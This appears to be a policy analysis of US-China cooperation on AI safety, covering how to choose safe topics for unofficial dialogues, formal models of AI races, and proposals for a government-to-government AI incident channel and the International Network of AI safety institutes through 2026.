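| Safety risks | Published research and possible paths to catastrophe | Problems seen only in non-public systems |
| Technical safety methods | Methods that do little to make AI more useful | Methods that improve safety and usefulness together |

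Anomaly detection, for example, is a technical safety method used to detect when an AI system is behaving unusually, perhaps because it has received an input very different from its training data. It passes the proliferation test fairly easily because it acts as a safeguard and does little to improve performance. It may also slow a system down through false alarms. The disclosure test is harder to pass because, if a method depends on the details of a particular system, explaining it could reveal something about that system. Participants could reduce this risk by discussing the general method and published examples.

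Reinforcement learning from human feedback does worse on the first test. This method trains a model to behave as people want, using their judgments of its answers. It can make the model safer, but it also makes the model more useful for almost any purpose, including harmful ones. The basic technique is public, so the concern is about unpublished improvements.

Discussing a topic that passes both tests can still leak sensitive information. If a participant mentions that a company has begun testing for a particular danger, others may infer that its models are close to posing that danger. Even if they are wrong, the false impression could do damage. Organizers therefore need to brief participants as well as check the agenda.

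The brief covers only leaks that result from the topics on the agenda. It excludes the possibility that attending a meeting makes someone an easier target for spies. It also does not settle how much safety benefit would justify a given risk of a leak. This gap is significant because Guest and Williams acknowledged that several discussions would be more productive if participants could use non-public information.

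### Whether disclosure speeds up a race

Guest and Williams also considered whether learning about a rival's capabilities might lead developers to cut corners on safety. They cited two formal models with different results.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race in which each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c − s* wins the race, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them.

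Suppose there are two teams, with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2. The model's formulas then give these probabilities of disaster:

- 0 percent if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own
- about 33 percent if each team knows only its own
- about 42 percent if both teams know both

Information is dangerous here because a leader who sees that a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. But when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking, public information can be safer than private information.

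*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a model of a race between two states. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety level, the first state wins with probability exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)], where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A state with a lead of 0.5 in *k* wins about 62 percent of the time if *m* is 1, but more than 99 percent if *m* is 10.

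In this model, disclosure leads states that discover they are far apart to compete less, and states that discover they are close to cut safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is more dangerous than private information only when *m* is high. The earlier model is the extreme case in which the leader always wins, so the two results are largely consistent. Neither model shows how far a small lead would decide a real AI race, which is the question that matters in practice.

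An appendix to the brief considers the related danger that countries may race because they overestimate their rivals. More information would correct underestimates as well as overestimates. Security agencies often assume the worst, but ChatGPT seems to have surprised many governments. Guest and Williams concluded that national security was a firmer reason to avoid unintended disclosure than racing was, and I see no result in either model that would overturn this.

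### Other ways to choose topics

A topic can be safe to discuss without being useful or likely to lead to agreement. Siddiqui and colleagues looked for common ground by examining 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, in their original languages. They coded 430 passages by risk or policy, then judged how far the two countries' views overlapped.

Overlap was strong on unreliable AI systems, limited transparency for users, the use of AI to improve safety, and consultation with outside groups. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities and weak on privacy. Siddiqui and colleagues suggested that track II dialogues discuss newer ideas, such as registering AI models and using AI to help test other AI, and assigned national security topics to official talks. This division fits the IAPS tests well, because governments can decide for themselves what to disclose in official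 talks.

One weakness of the study is that many of its American passages came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which has since been rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues also cautioned that common ground does not show where dialogue would be most valuable.

In a poll published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026, former US diplomat Jay Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six people from track II or AI safety work to rate twelve topics for official talks. They scored each topic from 1 to 5 on its importance and on the chance of meaningful progress. The former officials thought progress was more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and using AI to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about almost every topic.

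Four topics had the highest combined ratings: AI's role in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and nuclear risk. Several of these could involve the kind of secret information Guest and Williams wanted to keep out of track II dialogues. The poll was small, and Kimmel recruited participants through professional contacts and referrals, so the gap between the two groups is more informative than the exact ranking. People who have negotiated with China appear to expect much less from talks than people who organize unofficial ones.

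Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined joint technical work, which carries more risks than conversation. The risks they considered were leaks, advances in AI capabilities, and deliberate sabotage, such as a hidden "backdoor" in shared software. They judged shared safety protocols and research on verification (ways to check claims about AI systems) to be easier areas for cooperation than shared infrastructure or evaluations. The Open Skies Treaty is a precedent for verification with limited disclosure. It allowed observation flights over other countries, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

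Organizers can best use these methods in sequence. They can first list topics based on value and common ground, then use the IAPS tests to identify which parts of each topic are suitable for an unofficial meeting.

### The objection about concessions

Some American policymakers complain that the United States has to make concessions to China just to get a meeting. Guest and Williams raise this objection in a note but don't resolve it, acknowledging that a reader could accept their whole analysis and still oppose track II dialogues for this reason. Kimmel describes a related argument that China gives up little in direct talks and benefits when long negotiations delay policy changes. Kimmel replies that the two governments can keep export controls in economic channels, accept that they will never agree on censorship, and still discuss dangers that threaten both.

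The objection applies more strongly to official talks, because private experts cannot lift sanctions or relax export controls. Unofficial meetings could still do political harm if a government held back policies to protect the meetings. The best safeguard is to avoid making attendance conditional on any policy change. If China refuses to let its experts take part, the United States has lost little.

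### A visit to China in 2026

IAPS researchers have also taken part in such exchanges. In April 2026, Karson Elmgren traveled to Shanghai and Beijing with Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network to discuss the loss of human control over AI. They spoke at two conferences and met privately with researchers, officials and people from industry.

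Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe in *Ahead of Beijing* what each of them presented. Beall used Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint. Elmgren discussed layers of monitoring, research into how models work internally, and the use of AI to supervise other AI. Kelly adapted methods that intelligence agencies use to spot early signs of a crisis.

The topics are general enough to pass both IAPS tests, though discussing warning signs could become more sensitive if participants used unpublished incidents as examples. Kelly's FBI background and Beall's Pentagon background made it harder for critics at home to dismiss the group as naive about China, which is the kind of protection the 2023 report recommended. But the three wrote that they had "made the American case", which is closer to advocacy than to the joint investigation Guest and colleagues had in mind.

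They reported that there was a basis for structured dialogue and insisted that cooperation on shared risks "is not a concession". In their account, published just before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, they did not say which Chinese participants agreed with them or on what. This discretion protects the people involved, but it leaves outsiders with only the visitors' account as evidence that the talks went well.

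## Building official channels between governments

Private experts can identify shared dangers, but only governments can officially warn each other when something goes wrong. IAPS has worked on two channels for such warnings: a direct one between Washington and Beijing, and the International Network of national AI safety institutes. The direct channel made more progress in 2026.

### The opening in May 2026

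After President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two countries would set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described something narrower, saying he expected talks within four to eight weeks on a "protocol" to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors. Trump also mentioned discussing "guardrails". The scope and format of the talks remained unclear.

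In the provisional recommendations that followed, Elmgren and Koh proposed a channel for the two governments to warn each other about AI incidents. They defined an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. The definition excludes slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance.

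They thought the idea was more feasible than it looked because both governments had become more worried. Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model appears to have changed the Trump administration's approach to frontier AI, leading to an executive order that strengthened oversight. Xi had recently singled out "technological loss of control" as a concern. If both sides expect to benefit from a channel, neither has much reason to demand concessions for joining it. This would be less true if one government became much less worried than the other.

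### Why existing hotlines are not enough

The two countries already have a Beijing–Washington hotline and a Defense Telephone Link between their militaries. Elmgren and Koh identified four weaknesses in relying on these:

- **Speed.** The defense link requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call.
- **Expertise.** The people on the line may be unable to judge how serious a technical problem is.
- **Protocols.** The governments have no shared definitions or procedures for AI incidents.
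- **Resilience.** Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the air collision near Hainan in 2001. China also left the defense link dormant during House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the balloon incident of 2023.

Better staffing and preparation could fix the first three problems. The fourth is harder to fix, because a government that chooses to ignore one phone line can also ignore another. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* raises the same doubt, citing a call that the Chinese military did not connect.

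Elmgren and Koh's seven design principles try to make the channel cheap to maintain and give neither side much reason to close it:

1. It is bilateral, since the two countries lead in frontier AI and a small group is easier to coordinate.
2. It carries only technical information about incidents, and regular non-emergency exchanges keep it in working order.
3. It is voluntary, with no enforceable commitments and no one-sided advantages.
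4. It covers shared risks, such as theft, malfunctions, loss of control and misuse by non-state actors. Clearly hostile acts by a state belong elsewhere.
5. Both governments formally recognize it and provide for its renewal.
6. Civilian agencies run it, because political shocks may disrupt military contacts more easily.
7. It can later take on more topics or participants.

The voluntary design avoids a problem that undermined a 2015 agreement, in which the two governments promised not to support cyber theft for commercial gain. ChinaTalk calls it short-lived and unenforceable, and notes that neither side trusted the other to judge "intent". A warning that a system has malfunctioned does not require anyone to judge intent. But because the arrangement is voluntary, a government can stay silent when a warning would be most useful.

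Elmgren and Koh suggested that the State Department host the American side, with technical support from CAISI, the US counterpart to Britain's institute. The State Department already hosts the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. The foreign ministry and the CAC could host the Chinese side, with either in the lead. Elmgren and Guest had left the CAC, a regulator, off their list of recommended partners in 2024. The CAC is both a party organ and a state body, and Elmgren and Koh wanted it to take part only as a state body.

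They also proposed three tiers to govern when and how the two sides use the channel. The tiers draw on distinctions that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, makes between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one, so they probably follow a similar progression. Elmgren and Koh preferred the word "notification" to "reporting", which sounds like a regulatory duty.

### From an alert line to a standing dialogue

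In September 2026, Godek and Elmgren expanded the idea in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. Through their proposed dialogue, AIRID, the two governments would develop shared definitions of risks and incidents, routinely exchange information, set up notification procedures, and consult after an incident. Appointed representatives would lead a coordinating group, and subgroups under it would bring together technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists. The governments would introduce this structure in phases and adapt existing defense channels for military AI in the physical world.

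One of Elmgren and Koh's examples is the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Suppose a criminal group steals the weights of an American frontier model and spreads them online. Under the two proposals, the response might go as follows:

1. The governments have already agreed that such a theft counts as an incident and what a notice should contain.
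2. The developer tells CAISI, which helps establish what the thieves took and what the model can do.
3. The State Department notifies the Chinese foreign ministry and the CAC, giving technical facts but no accusations.
4. CAC specialists assess the danger, ask questions through the channel and alert Chinese companies that may be at risk.
5. Afterward, officials from both countries review whether the notice arrived in time and contained the right details, then revise the procedures.

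Step 3 is the hardest because a useful warning has to include some information about the model's capabilities, which IAPS advises experts not to reveal in unofficial meetings. Security officials may remove so much detail that the warning has little value.

The thieves' identity may also be unknown at first. If American officials suspect the Chinese state, the case may fall outside the channel's scope. The decision to use the channel would then depend on attribution, which Elmgren and Koh exclude from the channel's scope.

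### The maritime precedent

Godek and Elmgren based AIRID on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss how to avoid accidents between their ships and aircraft. They argue that the two countries can sustain talks if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see a benefit.

This fits poorly with the earlier preference for civilian agencies. Beijing suspended the maritime talks, along with other exchanges, in protest at Pelosi's visit in August 2022. Clark's *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety* reports that the working group had last met in December 2021, and it did not meet again until April 2024. In between, the Pentagon accused Chinese warplanes of many risky encounters with American and allied surveillance aircraft (The Washington Times, 2024). The talks were therefore not taking place when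 they would have been especially useful.

The talks later resumed, and U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026) hosted another session in Honolulu on May 28 and 29, 2026. The agreement is a reasonable model for a standing forum, where a long break mainly delays work on definitions and procedures, but a poor one for an emergency line, which has to work during a political crisis.

Civilian control would offer only limited protection, since China also suspended climate talks in August 2022. The governments could better protect incident notices by agreeing from the start that these will continue even if AIRID meetings stop. They might still break that promise, but the agreement would let a government protest by canceling a meeting without cutting off warnings.

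### Rival designs and doubts

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) proposed the more modest step of having officials exchange technical best practices without negotiating an agreement. The officials would discuss cybersecurity threats, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures, but not export controls, open-source policy or access to American models. MacCarthy and Schonander also wanted each delegation to include both senior officials and technical experts, a lesson they drew from the stalled Geneva talks of 2024.

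Their topics overlap with those of IAPS, but AIRID would require the governments to negotiate definitions and notification procedures. The Brookings design would be easier to start but less useful in an emergency, because exchanging best practices does not establish whom to call or what to tell them.

An article from Tsinghua CISS, a center for international security studies in Beijing, suggests organizing the dialogue around misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks. Misuse and malfunctions fit the IAPS channel well. Systemic risks often build up slowly, so they would suit AIRID's routine exchanges better than its incident notices.

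The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* raises a more basic problem, which is that at least nine American bodies have some role in frontier AI but none clearly controls model evaluations, release decisions or diplomacy on AI risks. A June 2026 executive order began to create a classified process for evaluating cyber capabilities, but the process is voluntary and incomplete. Responsibility in China is also spread across regulators, economic ministries, security agencies and the military.

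A serious difficulty for the IAPS proposal is that the State Department could run a channel and still hear about a theft too late to send a useful warning. Elmgren and Koh acknowledged that both countries' domestic systems for reporting incidents are underdeveloped. They argued that the governments should work on these systems and the channel at the same time, because AI risks are growing quickly and a channel takes time to build.

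### What the governments agreed

Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20, 2026 (Reuters, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system and kept chip export controls out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry described the session as the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

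Xi then made a state visit to the United States from September 23 to 25. The two governments agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), used "artificial intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

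The agreement matches the IAPS proposals in outline but leaves most of the details open:

| IAPS proposal | Public position by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|
| A dedicated channel for incidents | Agreed in September |
| A standing dialogue | Agreed, with the next round due in November |
| A shared definition of an incident | No threshold announced |
| The State Department and CAISI as American hosts | The Treasury led the talks, and the channel's staffing was unknown |
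| Consultation and review after an incident | No procedure announced |

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) identified the gaps in staffing and follow-up. The similarities do not show that IAPS influenced the agreement, since Bessent was already talking about a protocol in May.

The Treasury is a civilian agency, as IAPS wanted, but its leading role ties AI safety to trade. A dispute over tariffs or chips could therefore hold up the AI talks even if neither subject is on their agenda. On November 16, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days later, but analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal as threats to the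 improvement in relations.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions. Neither account explains how the countries would check compliance.

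It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place as a separate meeting. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on November 11 that Bessent said the countries had launched a new dialogue, but six days later EconoTimes still described the talks as upcoming. Trump and Xi were to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argued for regular contact in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. Elmgren and Koh also called for routine exchanges. A test message and a named contact on each side would be better evidence of a working channel than another statement by the presidents.

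### The International Network

China wants wider cooperation alongside the bilateral dialogue. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson welcomed further talks but repeated that China prefers to work through the United Nations.

IAPS's main work on multilateral cooperation concerns a smaller group. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States were due to hold the first meeting of the International Network in San Francisco in November 2024. Ahead of it, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, advised the members on what to work on and how to organize themselves. They favored work that was urgent for safety, suited to technical government bodies and better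 done together than separately. Three areas met these criteria:

- **Standards.** The Network could not set official standards, but it could build agreement on what a company's safety framework should contain. Such a framework says what precautions a developer will take as its models become more capable. Adan and colleagues left the acceptable level of risk outside the Network's work because it is more a question of values than of evidence.
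- **Information sharing.** Institutes could safely share lessons about their own organization, testing software and definitions of AI incidents. Test results are more sensitive. Companies may refuse voluntary testing if the results will circulate widely, and some results bear on national security.
- **Evaluations.** Members could develop better tests and make them more consistent across countries. Only institutes with existing intelligence-sharing relationships might share methods for testing national security risks.

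Adan and colleagues also proposed three levels of membership, partly to avoid a choice between fully including and fully excluding China:

| Level | Members | Rights | Possible place for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established institute or equivalent | Voting, leading working groups and using all shared resources | None proposed |
| Associate | Mainly countries with newer safety efforts | Joining working groups and using some resources, without a vote | The Chinese government |
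| Observer | Other governments, organizations, companies and experts | Joining particular groups or projects | Individual institutions or scientists |

Associate membership would let China discuss shared safety concerns without committing the core members to work with it on subjects such as human rights. Britain did something similar at the Bletchley summit, where Chinese officials attended only some meetings. If members did not want the Chinese government to take part, they could invite bodies such as Shanghai AI Lab or experts such as Andrew Yao and Xue Lan. Short projects would be a good trial, since any difficulties would end with them.

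The proposal is politically practical for the existing members but less attractive to China. A country that wants an equal say in global rules may not accept a seat without a vote. Adan and colleagues recognized that formal levels could disappoint some participants, but their design does not solve this problem.

They recommended a small secretariat for central coordination. The most developed institutes, probably the British and American ones, would hold permanent places, and one to three other members would rotate. Joint funding could support the secretariat and help poorer members take part. AI companies could join some working groups as observers, but they should continue to give access to unreleased models through agreements with individual institutes. Sharing that access across the whole Network would spread sensitive information too widely.

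The Network's later work has centered on evaluations. Its members ran joint tests of AI models, including a 2025 exercise on AI agents. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The ten founding members remained, and China was still not a member. The new name dropped the word "safety", as the American institute had done six months earlier. Adan and colleagues were right about the value of joint evaluations, but their plan for permanent British and American leadership depended on American commitment, which became less certain under Trump.

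IAPS researchers also co-wrote papers on the AI summit series and on international scientific assessments of AI risks. The 2024 paper on assessments favored a UN process with broad participation by governments, linked to a separate report, led by independent scientists, on advanced AI. Adan and colleagues thought the Network could contribute technical knowledge to both and gain legitimacy in return. China prefers the UN, so it may find this an easier way to work with the Network than joining it as an associate.
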